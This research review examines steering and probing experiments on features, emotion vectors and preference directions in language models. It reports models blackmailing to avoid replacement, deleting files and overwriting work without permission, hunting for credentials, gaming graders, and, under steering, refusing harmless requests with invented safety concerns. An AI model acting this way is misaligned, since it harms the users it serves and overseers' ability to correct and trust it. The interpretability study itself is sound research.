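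The evidence for a built-in negative connotation is weaker. Anthropic compared the feature's direction with its emotion vectors, and the ten closest were all for unpleasant, agitated emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The cosine similarity for these three was only 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Unrelated directions in a large model usually score even closer to zero, so this small overlap is probably not due to chance. Researchers could test whether the connotation causes the refusals by removing the emotional part of the feature's direction and steering with the rest. If it does, refusals should become rarer.

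Another possible, simpler explanation for the refusals is that steering makes the model misread the user's request. Anthropic adds the direction at every token, so it changes how the model represents the request as well as its own actions. If the model takes an ordinary request for a dangerous one, it may refuse it just as it would refuse a request for malware. The feature would then be acting in its descriptive role. Adding the direction only at tokens the model writes while searching for credentials would help distinguish this misreading from a reaction to the model's own conduct.

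Other features active in the session are better candidates for a motive than the feature for unsafe code. One fired when the model persisted after each failure, another when it tried a fallback method, and a third, which responds to words like "jackpot", became more active as the model got closer to what it was looking for. Anthropic speculates that the model's desire to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk. On this view, the unsafe code feature represents a reason against the misconduct, even though its label fits the misconduct best and it was active throughout.

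### Calm models that delete files

Anthropic also studied cases in which Mythos Preview did something hard to undo without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. The researchers cut off real transcripts just before the destructive act and had the model continue them many times while steering it with different vectors. Adding vectors for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive acts more common, while adding vectors for frustration or paranoia made them rarer.

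They attribute this to how much the model deliberates. When it stops to think, it usually notices the risk, and steering towards positive emotions made it stop less often. They also tested persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and which are derived from models acting out personalities. Vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. Directions derived from descriptions and from performances therefore affected the same behaviour, apparently by changing how much the model deliberated.

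The model's unsteered behaviour fits this account. In otherwise similar transcripts, positive-emotion vectors were more active before destructive acts than before the model paused to think, and negative-emotion and rigour vectors were less active. This makes it more likely that the emotion vectors affect its behaviour in normal use. But a state can make an action more likely by removing something that would have stopped it. A relaxed model may therefore delete files without finding deletion attractive, just as relaxed drivers may speed without enjoying breaking the law.

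The results also seem to conflict with those for Sonnet 4.5, in which adding "calm" reduced both blackmail and cheating. But the models and behaviours differ. The blackmail came out of long reasoning about how to avoid replacement, whereas the destructive acts tended to happen when the model did not stop to reason. Making a model less agitated could plausibly help in one case and harm in the other. If so, an emotion vector does not consistently produce good or bad conduct, and its effect on one task is a poor guide to its effect on another.

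### Adding, subtracting and removing

Steering a feature upwards can show that activating it strongly enough produces a behaviour in a given setting. The model may still not need the feature when it behaves that way without steering. Wang and colleagues trained some models on human-written datasets and found that a few gave misaligned answers even though the toxic persona feature was not very active. Many of those answers were close to incoherent, so this is only weak evidence of a second route to misalignment. However, the steering results do not rule one out.

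A feature's natural activation may also be too weak to produce the behaviour. When only 5 percent of the training data was malicious code or bad health advice, the toxic persona feature was substantially more active, but the misalignment score was zero. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which again scored zero on the main test. That model became more deceptive in other tests, though, so the feature may have reflected a problem that the main test missed.

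Subtracting a feature seems to test whether a behaviour needs it, but subtraction can do more than remove it. An SAE feature's activity never falls below zero, whereas steering can push the model's activity as far as one likes in the opposite direction. In the toy SAE with three features, removing "gaming a grader" from the article token leaves (3, 0.5), and "cooking" stays off. Subtracting 6 from the same token gives (3, −4), and the "cooking" feature becomes

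$$-0.6\times 3+(-0.8)\times(-4)-0.5=0.9$$

The model might now stop gaming the grader because it has started on a recipe.

This matters for the toxic persona feature because other features can also suppress misalignment. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), Dupré la Tour examined the features whose activity fell most after the training on bad advice. The one with the largest drop is most active on web pages that explain things to consumers and, in chats, at the start of the assistant's reply. Adding it back reduced misalignment to below 1 percent in all the misaligned models, with less than 1 percent of answers incoherent. But subtracting features of this kind from the original model often did little to make it misaligned, whereas steering with the toxic persona feature could both cause and suppress misalignment.

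OpenAI takes this asymmetry to mean that some features drive misalignment and others protect against it. Stopping a behaviour by changing a feature doesn't by itself show that the feature caused it, just as putting out a fire with water doesn't show that a lack of water started it. To test whether subtracting the toxic persona feature works by removing a cause of misalignment, researchers could check whether the subtraction also increases the helpful-assistant feature's activation, then repeat the experiment with that activation held fixed.

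### Strengths a model may never reach

Researchers usually choose steering strengths for their effect. Wang and colleagues used the highest strength that kept incoherent answers to 10 percent, and Vetter and colleagues used the strength that produced the most misalignment within the same limit. This is a sensible way to find features that can control a behaviour, but the results show roughly how much a feature can do when steered, and its ordinary contribution may be much smaller.

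The preference experiment gives a rough idea of the gap. Over the 64 activities, the natural readings of the "blissful" vector ran from −0.019 to 0.038. If these are fractions of the activity's typical size, as the steering strengths are, then a strength of 0.5 is about 13 times the highest natural reading. If the effect on ratings is also proportional to strength, the full natural range of 0.057 would be worth

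$$212\times\frac{0.057}{0.5}\approx 24\ \text{points}$$

The model's favourite and least favourite activities are nearly 2,400 points apart, so the 212-point effect of steering does not by itself show that the vectors account for much of what the model prefers. They could contribute far more in practice, because the effect may be steeper at low steering strengths and related emotions such as "happy" and "joyful" would normally rise together with "blissful".

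The blackmail and cheating results are stronger in this respect because a steering strength of only 0.05 had large effects. Sofroniew and colleagues also ran six versions of the blackmail scenario 50 times each without steering. The versions that produced more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" activity before the model had written anything. Higher activity was therefore associated with more blackmail both when it occurred naturally and when modest steering added it. However, the researchers added the same amount of desperation at every token, while natural activity rises and falls, peaking as the model weighs its options and decides on blackmail. To match normal conditions more closely, they could record the vector's activity in a run that ends in blackmail and reproduce those values, token by token, in a run of the same scenario that would otherwise end without it.

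The conclusion also depends on which behaviors researchers measure. As they added more of the "angry" vector, the blackmail rate peaked at a strength of 0.025 and then fell. At 0.1, the model often told the whole company about the affair instead of using it to bargain. Subtracting a lot of "calm" had a similar result. Measuring only the blackmail rate would have made it look as if extreme anger made the model safer.

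### Salience and attraction

Steering a feature can increase a behaviour by making the model consider it. Suppose a model is trying to finish a user's task and has not considered reading another program's memory. Turning up a feature for risky code might lead it to consider this, and it would then read the memory because it was already trying to finish the task. Anthropic explains the increase in misconduct under moderate steering this way. On that explanation, the feature leads the model to consider misconduct as a means to the user's goal, but does not make misconduct more attractive to it.

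Mentioning the option in the prompt can separate the two effects, because the option is then salient with or without steering. If turning up the feature still makes the model more likely to take the option, salience is probably not the whole explanation. Another test is to make the risky method useless but keep it just as salient. A model whose only objective is to finish the task should then abandon the method, while a model for which using risky methods has become an objective in itself might not.

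The preference experiment already meets part of this standard, because the question spelled out both activities. Steering might still have drawn more attention to one of them. But steering with "blissful" and steering with "hostile" at the same strength would both have done that, and they had opposite effects on the model's choices. So something about how good or bad the activity seemed must have mattered, even if misreading the activity caused part of the change.

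However, "blissful" is not tied to any particular activity. It raised the ratings of whatever activities the researchers attached it to, much as "desperate" strengthened whatever aim the scenario supplied. The "unsafe and risky code" feature does represent a particular kind of conduct, but salience and alarm explain the steering results at least as well as attraction does. The toxic persona feature falls between these cases because it evokes a character with many bad aims rather than one particular aim. The most informative experiment on a feature such as Feature 30277 in the Llama model would combine these tests. Researchers would name a reward-model bias in the prompt, remove the feature's natural activation while the model writes its reply, and test whether the model becomes less likely to exploit the bias while still describing it correctly.

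## Do models have features that are active only when acting?

Most features that researchers have steered are active during descriptions of a behavior as well as during the behavior itself. If motivation requires a state that occurs only when the model pursues an objective, researchers should look for features that are active only then. An obvious way is to record a model's activity while it reads an article about gaming a grader and again while the Assistant games one, then see which features are active only the second time.

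But these two situations differ in two ways, which the table separates. The article describes gaming that has already happened, whereas the Assistant has yet to take its next step. The article is also about other people, whereas the Assistant is the persona the model itself is playing.

| | Someone else's conduct | The conduct of the model's own persona |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | An article says that students gamed a grader | The transcript shows that the Assistant has just opened the grader's file |
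| Producing | A character in a story is about to game a grader | The Assistant is about to game its grader |

"Producing" here means preparing the next words, which a model also does while it reads. A feature specific to the model's own pursuit of an objective would be active only when the Assistant is about to game its grader or is already doing so. A feature that was also active for the character in the story would represent an upcoming step regardless of who takes it. The available experiments mostly vary only one of the two differences at a time.

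### Noticing a task and doing it

A language model given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" will usually continue with "slow" without being told to give opposites. Kharlapenko and colleagues studied how Gemma 1 2B, a small open model from Google, does this. They used 23 simple tasks, such as translating a word, naming a country's capital and picking the first item in a list.

Two earlier teams had found that averaging a model's activity at the arrows, over many prompts for one task, gives a "task vector". Adding this vector at the arrow in a prompt without examples, such as "fast →", makes the model do the task anyway. Kharlapenko and colleagues wanted to know which features the vector is made of. Passing it through an SAE gave more than ten features, most of them irrelevant, partly because an average over many prompts is unlike the activity that SAEs learn to rebuild. So they searched for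 a better mixture. If $\theta_i$ is the amount of feature $i$, the mixture is

$$v_\theta=\sum_i\theta_i\,W^{dec}_i$$

and they adjusted the amounts to minimise

$$-\log P(\text{correct answer}\mid v_\theta\text{ added})+\lambda\sum_i|\theta_i|$$

The first term is small when the mixture makes the model answer correctly without examples, and the second term removes features that contribute little. Across several models, this removed 50 to 80 percent of the features while preserving the vector's effect.

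The remaining features included task-execution features, which are active just before the model would complete the task. The researchers also traced which other features affected the answers and found task-detection features, which are active on the word that completes the task. The table shows how each kind's total activity is divided among the tokens in the prompts.

| Token | Task-execution features | Task-detection features |
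|---|---|---|
| Word to be transformed | 3.2% | 3.22% |
| Arrow | 89.80% | 0.0% |
| Answer | 6.46% | 96.76% |
| Line break | 0.54% | 0.01% |

Each example contains one token of each type, so a feature equally active everywhere would have about 25 percent in each row. The two kinds of feature are therefore almost completely separated, even though both concern the same task.

The detection and execution features are also causally connected. The detection features are strongest in layer 11 and the execution features in layer 12. When the researchers removed a task's main detection feature, the task's main execution feature usually became much less active. They kept the attention patterns fixed, so the drop didn't come from the model attending to different tokens. The connection was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and putting a verb into its "-ing" form. Adding an execution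 feature at the arrow in a prompt without examples made the correct answer more likely. Most of these features helped with only one task, but some helped with several closely related ones, such as translations between different pairs of languages.

In this case, the model uses different features to register that something has been done and to prepare to do it, but the first kind helps activate the second. Dismissing the first kind as mere description because it is active only on completed examples would therefore miss one of the causes of the model's answer.

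However, the execution features are also active when the model is only reading text that a person wrote. Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for the passages of ordinary web text that activate these features most. The feature for opposites is active on "and" in phrases like "hot and cold", and one for translation into English is active just before the translation in phrases like "joie de vivre (joy of life)". Even the 89.80 percent figure comes from prompts in which the researchers had already written answers after the arrows.

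An execution feature for gaming graders, if one exists, might be inactive on an article about a past cheating scandal but active when the Assistant is about to cheat. It would presumably also be active when a character in a novel is about to cheat. It is unclear whether such features exist for complicated conduct, because each of these tasks takes about one word to complete.

A single execution feature also doesn't account for everything a model does to perform a task. The researchers had to remove several hundred features, counted separately at each type of token, before performance fell sharply. Subtracting individual features had less specific effects than adding them, and subtracting some features unrelated to any particular task substantially reduced performance.

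### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Refusing a dangerous request is closer to the behaviour that safety researchers care about than naming opposites is. Earlier work had found a single direction that controls whether a model refuses, and researchers often assumed that this direction represents harmfulness. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by studying cases in which a model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

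They recorded the activity of Qwen and Llama chat models at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. They chose these tokens because removing the markers makes a model much less likely to refuse, which suggests that refusal sometimes forms at the markers. At each token, they averaged the activity for harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which average was closer to the activity for harmful requests that the model accepted, and did the same for harmless requests that it refused.

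| Request | End of the request | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model complies | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | Closer to accepted harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

The activity at the end of the request mainly reflects what the user is asking for, while the activity a few tokens later mainly reflects what the model is about to do. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request by taking the difference between the average activity for harmful and harmless requests. They derived a refusal direction at the later position. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1, so they are nearly perpendicular.

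Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so this effect alone doesn't show that the two do different things. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, which reverses the usual link between harm and refusal. For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

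The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a direction that just makes the model say "No" would also leave that answer unchanged. The bomb example is more informative. Without steering, the model answered that the request could cause harm, but adding the refusal direction changed its answer to "No". Pushing the model towards refusal is unlikely to have made a bomb seem safe, so the direction probably promotes words like "No" and "Sorry" more or less directly.

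In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, a reader similarly argued that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. One of the researchers agreed that the direction may work in this shallow way, and thought it worth asking whether models represent declining to answer at all. The refusal direction may therefore trigger the act of refusing without representing a reason to refuse.

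The harmfulness direction more plausibly represents a reason for refusing, and it can be active even when the model doesn't refuse. Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, and training a model to comply with harmful requests hardly changes the harmfulness signal. A classifier based on this signal was right about 75 percent of the requests that had used persuasion to get past Qwen2, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text. This resembles Smith's example of depression, in which a person's judgment remains after their motivation is gone.

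Post-training may strengthen the link between how a model judges something and how it acts. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a study of an open model, took harmfulness directions from successive stages of training and used them to steer the finished assistant. Directions from late in pre-training had modest effects of the expected kind, while those from post-training were much more effective. The model may have learned to recognise harm by reading and later learned to act on that recognition, although the direction itself may also have changed.

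The refusal direction tracks what the model will do, but Zhao and colleagues compared only requests addressed to the model, so their results don't show whether the direction is active only when the model itself refuses. Testing this would also require measuring the direction while the model reads about someone else's refusal, such as a scene in a novel where a clerk is about to turn down an applicant.

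### Whose emotion is it?

In their study of emotion vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for representations tied to particular speakers. They had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion, such as an excited human talking to a melancholy assistant. For each emotion, they derived four vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activity, one for each combination of whose emotion it was (the human's or the assistant's) and whose turn it was.

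The vector for the human's anger while the human is speaking was very similar to the one for the Assistant's anger while the Assistant is speaking. The two vectors for the anger of whoever is not speaking were also very similar to each other, but they were nearly at right angles to the vectors for the current speaker. The two vectors for the Assistant's anger therefore did not resemble each other, although they should have if the model had a special way of representing the Assistant's emotions. The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

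The model therefore seems to distinguish speakers much as the words "I" and "you" do. "I" refers to the Assistant only when the Assistant is talking. This helps explain how a model can track which speaker is in which state, which it could not do with a single vector for anger. But it doesn't give the Assistant a representation of its own, because the current-speaker vector for anger applies equally to an angry user when the user is talking.

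The original emotion vectors, which came from stories, resemble the current-speaker vectors more than the others. Their activity also changes when the Assistant is about to speak. In eight test conversations, the user's apparent emotion differed from the one a helpful assistant would express, as when someone announces putting their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The vectors' activity during the Assistant's reply had a correlation of 0.87 with their activity at the colon that opens the Assistant's turn, but only 0.59 with their activity at the end of the user's message. So the model prepares the emotional tone of the reply before writing any of it, using vectors that also apply to characters in stories.

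Even during the user's turn, these vectors can reflect more than the user's feelings. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers while the model was still reading the cheerful message. This activity evidently reflected the danger of the dose, which the user had not noticed. So the vectors' activity during the user's turn can already reflect something that will matter for the model's reply.

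Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a lasting state that would show what a character feels even while the character talks about something else. They trained a probe to tell 15 emotions apart in dialogues where the speaker expressed an emotion, hid it, or had no occasion to show it. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe was right 39 percent of the time when the speaker discussed a neutral topic and 71 to 83 percent in the other conditions, compared with about 7 percent for guessing.

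These scores probably reflect quirks of the dialogues that the probe learned, rather than a hidden emotional state that the model keeps active. When the researchers ran the probe on a large collection of ordinary documents, its readings were very low, and the passages with the highest readings had little discernible emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that a lasting state, if there is one, may not correspond to a direction, or the model may store it at earlier tokens and retrieve it through attention when needed. Similarly, a model might form an aim early in a task and retrieve it only at the few points where it has to choose, so that no feature for the aim stays active in between.

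### The Assistant, a dog and a character in a story

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared a broader range of speakers. Gemma-3-4B-IT, another small model from Google, produced 42,500 short passages. In some, it replied to users as the Assistant or as one of four assigned personas: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. In the rest, it wrote stories about characters. The messages to the Assistant and the personas were mostly emotional, because the researchers expected strong feelings to bring out differences between the speakers.

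They used SAEs at three layers and recorded which features were active between the user's turn and the reply, on "you" in the user's message, and on "I" in the model's own text. They kept only features that were active often enough, differed between speakers, and had a consistent effect when steered. This left 108, 225 and 196 features at the three layers, out of tens of thousands. They counted a feature as present in a setting if its average activity there was at least half its highest average in any setting.

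| Layer | Assistant and role-play | Assistant and story | Role-play and story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| 17 | 44 | 7 | 14 |
| 22 | 24 | 4 | 7 |

The Assistant shares far more of these features with the role-played personas than with characters in stories. However, the researchers had discarded features that were about equally active in every setting, so the small overlap between the Assistant and story characters doesn't show that the model uses few of the same features for both. For example, a deception feature that was equally active in all three settings would not appear in the table.

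Some of the remaining features bring out typical Assistant behaviour when amplified. For example, they make the janitor repeatedly offer help or ask whether the user has questions. On average, features for such traits were active in 82 percent of the Assistant's replies and 57 percent of role-played replies, but in at most about 2 percent of the stories. One of them, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5 percent of replies from every speaker.

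These are the closest things in the study to features of the model's own persona. But a simpler explanation for their absence from stories is that the prompts asked for stories about a character's emotions, so there was no upset user to comfort. One could test this by having a distressed user ask for a story, or by asking for a story in which a nurse comforts a patient. The model is writing in all three settings, so they don't show whether the features would be active when it reads an article about a helpful assistant.

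Steering can also mislead about what a feature marks. One feature at layer 9 was active in every story sample, and the researchers' measure of relative activity assigned all of its activity to stories. Yet amplifying it makes the model comment on how a story should be written instead of writing it, which brings the Assistant back in as a narrator. This effect alone might suggest that the feature marks the Assistant.

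Danilov and colleagues found no feature that simply gives the model the Assistant's way of speaking, but they found two that make its writing more vivid and theatrical. Subtracting them restores the Assistant's usual plain style. One of them, feature 133, was active in 4.3 percent of the Assistant's replies and in all the stories. It was active in at least 97.5 percent of the replies from the janitor, the robot and the dog, but only 45 percent of those from the teacher, who speaks most like the Assistant. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar feature was never active in the Assistant's single replies and was active in at least 99.8 percent of those from each persona.

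The Assistant's style may thus be what the model produces when nothing marks it as playing another character. If its pursuit of objectives works similarly, researchers might never find a feature that means "this is my own aim". The model might instead have features that mark an aim as a character's, and it would act on any aim without such a mark. Even the mark would not be fully reliable. When users expressed stress, feature 133 was active in 23 percent of the Assistant's replies, some of which included stage directions.

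### Could researchers have missed such a feature?

None of these experiments found a feature that is active only when the model's own persona pursues an objective. But the model only completed word pairs, answered or refused single requests, and wrote passages of about 50 tokens. Pursuing an objective through hours of work on a coding task might involve states that none of these short tasks would activate.

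The methods also favour common features. Danilov and colleagues discarded features that were active in less than 40 percent of samples at the tokens between turns. This threshold suits a search for what is typical of a speaker, but it would discard a feature that was active only on the rare occasions when the Assistant cheats. They set the threshold fairly low because an SAE often splits one concept among two or three features, each covering only some of the cases. For some word tasks, Kharlapenko and colleagues likewise found several detection features tied to particular words and no general one, which they attribute to the limits of their SAEs.

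Ablation could miss an act-specific feature even if it were in the dictionary, because another part of the model may produce the same behaviour when that feature is removed. In a preliminary check, Danilov and colleagues found that removing a single feature rarely changed a behaviour they knew was tied to it. They relied on steering instead, but at twice each feature's highest observed level, well outside its normal range.

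An SAE can also make a feature look act-specific when nothing in the model is. Suppose that one number in a model's activity, $x_1$, is 1 when the topic is gaming a grader and 0 otherwise. Another, $x_2$, is 1 when the Assistant is writing and 0 otherwise. The model represents the Assistant gaming a grader as (1, 1), with no separate state for the combination. An SAE could describe this with one feature for each number. But it could also learn three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

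$$f_{\text{topic}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad f_{\text{Assistant}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad f_{\text{both}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sqrt{2}\,(x_1+x_2-1)\big)$$

| Situation | Activity | Topic | Assistant | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an article about gaming a grader | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The Assistant writes a poem | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The Assistant games a grader | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

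Both dictionaries rebuild the activity perfectly. When the Assistant games a grader, the penalty on active features is $2\lambda$ for the two-feature version and $1.41\lambda$ for the three-feature version. Training therefore favours the three-feature version if the dictionary has room for the extra feature. A researcher using the three-feature version would conclude that the model has one feature for reading about gaming a grader and another for doing it, although the model uses the same direction for both.

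The opposite error is also possible. If an SAE's training text contained few examples of a model acting, the SAE may lack a feature for a state that the model enters only when acting.

Comparing the model's activity directly would avoid both problems. Let $\bar{x}_{s,a}$ be the average activity just before speaker $s$ takes action $a$. The speaker is either the Assistant or a character in a story, and the action is either gaming a grader or solving the problem honestly. Researchers could calculate

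$$d=(\bar{x}_{\text{Assistant, games}}-\bar{x}_{\text{Assistant, honest}})-(\bar{x}_{\text{character, games}}-\bar{x}_{\text{character, honest}})$$

The first difference removes anything present in all of the Assistant's work, such as a marker for its turn. Subtracting the second removes anything present whenever anyone games a grader, including any execution feature. In the toy example, $d$ is correctly zero. Other differences would stay small only if the character and the Assistant faced the same problem and took the same steps up to that point.

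If $d$ were nonzero in a real model, it could be part of the Assistant's motive for cheating or a warning against it. The model might represent gaming a grader as forbidden to the Assistant but not to a fictional villain, in which case $d$ could reflect a reason against the act, like the alarm that seems to accompany Mythos Preview's feature for unsafe code. Removing $d$ at its natural level just before the Assistant cheats would help tell these apart, because the Assistant should cheat less if $d$ is part of its motive and more if $d$ is a warning.

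## Can a representation shared by many characters still drive a choice?

A model might use one representation of how favourable something is for all the characters it plays, with the active character determining what scores highly. It might then not need separate motivational features for each character. Gilg and colleagues looked for such a representation in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. In Gemma, their "preference vector" changes the model's choices whichever of several characters it is playing.

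### From choices to a direction

The researchers showed the model two tasks at a time, told it to choose one and complete it, and recorded which one it began. The tasks included real user queries, competition mathematics and harmful requests. An early report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, explains how they turned the choices into scores. Each task took part in about 15 comparisons, and a fitting procedure gave it a utility $\mu$ such that

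$$P(\text{A chosen over B})=\Phi(\mu_A-\mu_B)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model picks A half the time if the utilities are equal, 84 percent of the time if A's is higher by 1, and 98 percent if it is higher by 2. When the researchers repeated the procedure with different random seeds, the new utilities correlated with the original ones at 0.94, so the preferences are fairly stable.

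To train the probe, they had the model read each task by itself and recorded its activity $x_i$ at the token that ends the user's message. They then used ridge regression, which finds the direction $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i\left(\mu_i-w\cdot x_i-b\right)^2+\alpha\|w\|^2$$

The first term fits the probe's scores to the utilities. The second keeps $w$ small, so that the probe relies less on chance patterns in the training tasks. The direction $w$ is the preference vector. The model had nothing to choose between while it read a single task, so $w$ cannot just mark the option the model is about to pick.

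### Does the vector represent liking or subject matter?

Gemma tends to choose tasks involving mathematics and fiction and to avoid harmful requests, so a probe that only recognised these subjects would predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues therefore required an evaluative representation to do more than predict choices accurately on new tasks. Its scores should also change when the model's preferences change, and steering with it should change what the model chooses.

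On new tasks, the probe's scores had a correlation of about 0.87 with Gemma's utilities. The early report also gives a correlation of 0.82 on subjects that the researchers had left out of training. A probe trained on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that summarises a text's meaning as a list of numbers, had a correlation of only 0.35. Subject matter therefore explains some, but far from all, of Gemma's preferences.

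To change the preferences, the researchers told Gemma to play Damien Kross, a character who enjoys suffering and finds constructive tasks disgusting. For the Assistant, the probe's scores for harmful requests averaged 4.52 lower than its scores for harmless rewrites of the same requests. For Kross, they averaged 1.15 higher. A text-encoder probe, tested with the same character description, still scored the harmful requests lower.

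The vector also responds to much smaller changes. Another test used ten-sentence character biographies that differed in one sentence, such as whether the character finds talks about AI fascinating or dull. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the probe's scores ranked the task that matched the changed sentence first out of 50.

The reversal for Kross appeared only when the researchers read the vector at the end of a reply they had supplied. At the end of the user's message, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank towards zero but did not change sign. In Qwen, the gap shrank at both points without changing sign. The character's own evaluation was therefore clearest once the text included the character's reply.

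### Changing the choice

For the steering test, the researchers added the vector to Gemma's activity at the tokens describing one task and subtracted it at the tokens describing the other. The chance that Gemma chose a given task rose from about 1 percent with the strongest subtraction at that task's tokens to about 99 percent with the strongest addition. The strongest steering was 6 percent of the activity's typical size. The researchers chose that limit after seeing the results, but this matters little for so large an effect.

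The early report found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, even though it used pairs on which the model was undecided. Later tests showed that steering works best at layer 23 of 62 and hardly at all after layer 35. The early experiments used a direction from layer 31, which may explain much of the difference.

Another experiment suggests that, after reading the tasks, Gemma stores its choice at the token that ends the user's message. The researchers ran a pair of tasks in reverse order, copied the activity at that token, and pasted it into a run with the original order. This reversed Gemma's choice in 57 percent of cases. In a smaller set, the reversal rate was 84 percent, and it was still 31 percent when the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks. So part of what the token stores seems to be which position to pick, regardless of the task there. Such a state is close to the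 model's output, but it reveals little about why the model prefers that option.

Steering a task's tokens may also change how the model interprets the task. In one experiment, the researchers paired business requests that hid an ethical problem, such as a finance chief tipping off a friend about an unannounced takeover, with harmless versions. Without steering, Gemma never reported an ethical problem in the harmless versions. It reported one 49 percent of the time when the researchers subtracted the vector from the passage that corresponded to the problem, but only 2 percent of the time when they subtracted it from a neutral passage elsewhere.

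Lowering the evaluation of a passage therefore produced a false belief about what the passage said. Some of the vector's effect on choices may work the same way, as with the "blissful" emotion vector.

### One scale for opposed preferences

A toy model shows how one direction can serve characters who want opposite things. Let $b$ be 1 for a harmless task and −1 for a harmful one, and let $p$ be 1 when the model plays the Assistant and −1 when it plays Kross. The vector's score for a task is

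$$v=p\,b$$

and the model chooses between tasks by comparing their scores, with the same $\Phi$ as before.

| Character | Steering | Harmless task | Harmful task | Chance of choosing the harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | None | 1 | −1 | 98% |
| Kross | None | −1 | 1 | 2% |
| Assistant | −2 on harmless, +2 on harmful | −1 | 1 | 2% |
| Kross | +2 on harmless, −2 on harmful | 1 | −1 | 98% |

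In the gated circuit for gaming a grader, the shared feature stood for one aim, and a later gate determined whether that aim affected the output. Here the character has its effect earlier, by determining which tasks score highly. The rest of the model then chooses the higher-scoring task, regardless of the character. A shared representation can therefore drive opposite choices without any further state specific to one character's actions.

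A high score on the vector means that the current character favours something, but you have to look elsewhere in the model's activity to find out what. A feature for gaming graders identifies a possible aim but doesn't show whether the character favours it. If the two were linked, so that gaming a grader scored highly on the vector while the Assistant was working, there would be much stronger evidence that the model wants to game its grader.

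Gemma was playing the characters in these experiments, so it would be useful to know how the vector responds when the Assistant only reads about a character, such as an article about a mathematician who loves proofs. If the vector scored proofs highly because the mathematician loves them, it would represent the preferences of whoever the text is about, and a high score would not show that the model's own character favoured anything.

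Steering in open-ended conversation gives some further evidence that the vector's effect depends on the active character. On questions about the character's outlook, adding the vector under the Kross prompt raised another model's rating of how evil the answers were from 3.14 to 4.9. For the Assistant, the rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale, at every steering strength. Subtracting the vector under the Kross prompt made the model sound like the Assistant again.

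Gilg and colleagues conclude that the vector amplifies whichever character is active, but part of the effect may come from suppressing refusals. Without steering, Gemma declined to play Kross when asked what makes a meaningful life, and recommended connection and growth. With steering, it praised "a betrayal delivered with style". The vector also raised the Assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 percent.

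Strongly subtracting the vector made the Assistant refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns. Strongly adding it also sometimes led to refusals, with the Assistant turning down work as beneath it, so the vector is not simply the refusal direction with its sign reversed.

### How much do the characters share?

The researchers also trained a separate probe for the Assistant and for each of six prompted characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and Kross. They then applied each probe to the model's activity while it played the others. In all 42 pairings, the probe trained on one character predicted the other's preferences better than the first character's own preferences did.

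The predictions had an average correlation of only about 0.44. They also remained biased towards the character that supplied the training data. With the Assistant excluded, they had a correlation of 0.67 with that character's preferences and only 0.43 with those of the character they were supposed to predict. Each probe thus seems to combine a scale shared across characters with the tastes of the one it was trained on. In an earlier abstract, Gilg and colleagues called the representation "largely shared across personas", but in the October 2026 version they claim only that some preference information transfers.

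The sharing almost disappeared in a test with a character trained into the model's weights. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist and compared it with the original Assistant. A probe trained on each character predicted that character's own preferences well, with correlations of 0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. The correlation fell to −0.10 when the Assistant's probe was applied to the sadist, and to 0.05 when the sadist's probe was applied to the Assistant. In a smaller Llama model, however, a probe trained on the original Assistant transferred to some extent to all 11 characters that other researchers had trained into its weights, including one that had learned to hide malice in helpful-looking advice.

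Directions other than the preference vector also predict choices. When the researchers removed the vector from the recorded activity and trained a new probe on what was left, the probe did almost as well on tasks like those in the training data but much worse on subjects left out of training. A second direction predicted the preferences of different characters nearly as well as the preference vector did.

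Removing the vector while Gemma was choosing left 98 to 99 percent of its choices unchanged, even at the layer where steering works best. Removing a random direction changed more of them. This seriously weakens the case for a motivational role, although the other predictive directions may serve as backups. Researchers could test this by removing several of them at once. The evidence so far shows that the vector can control Gemma's choices, but not that those choices normally depend on it.

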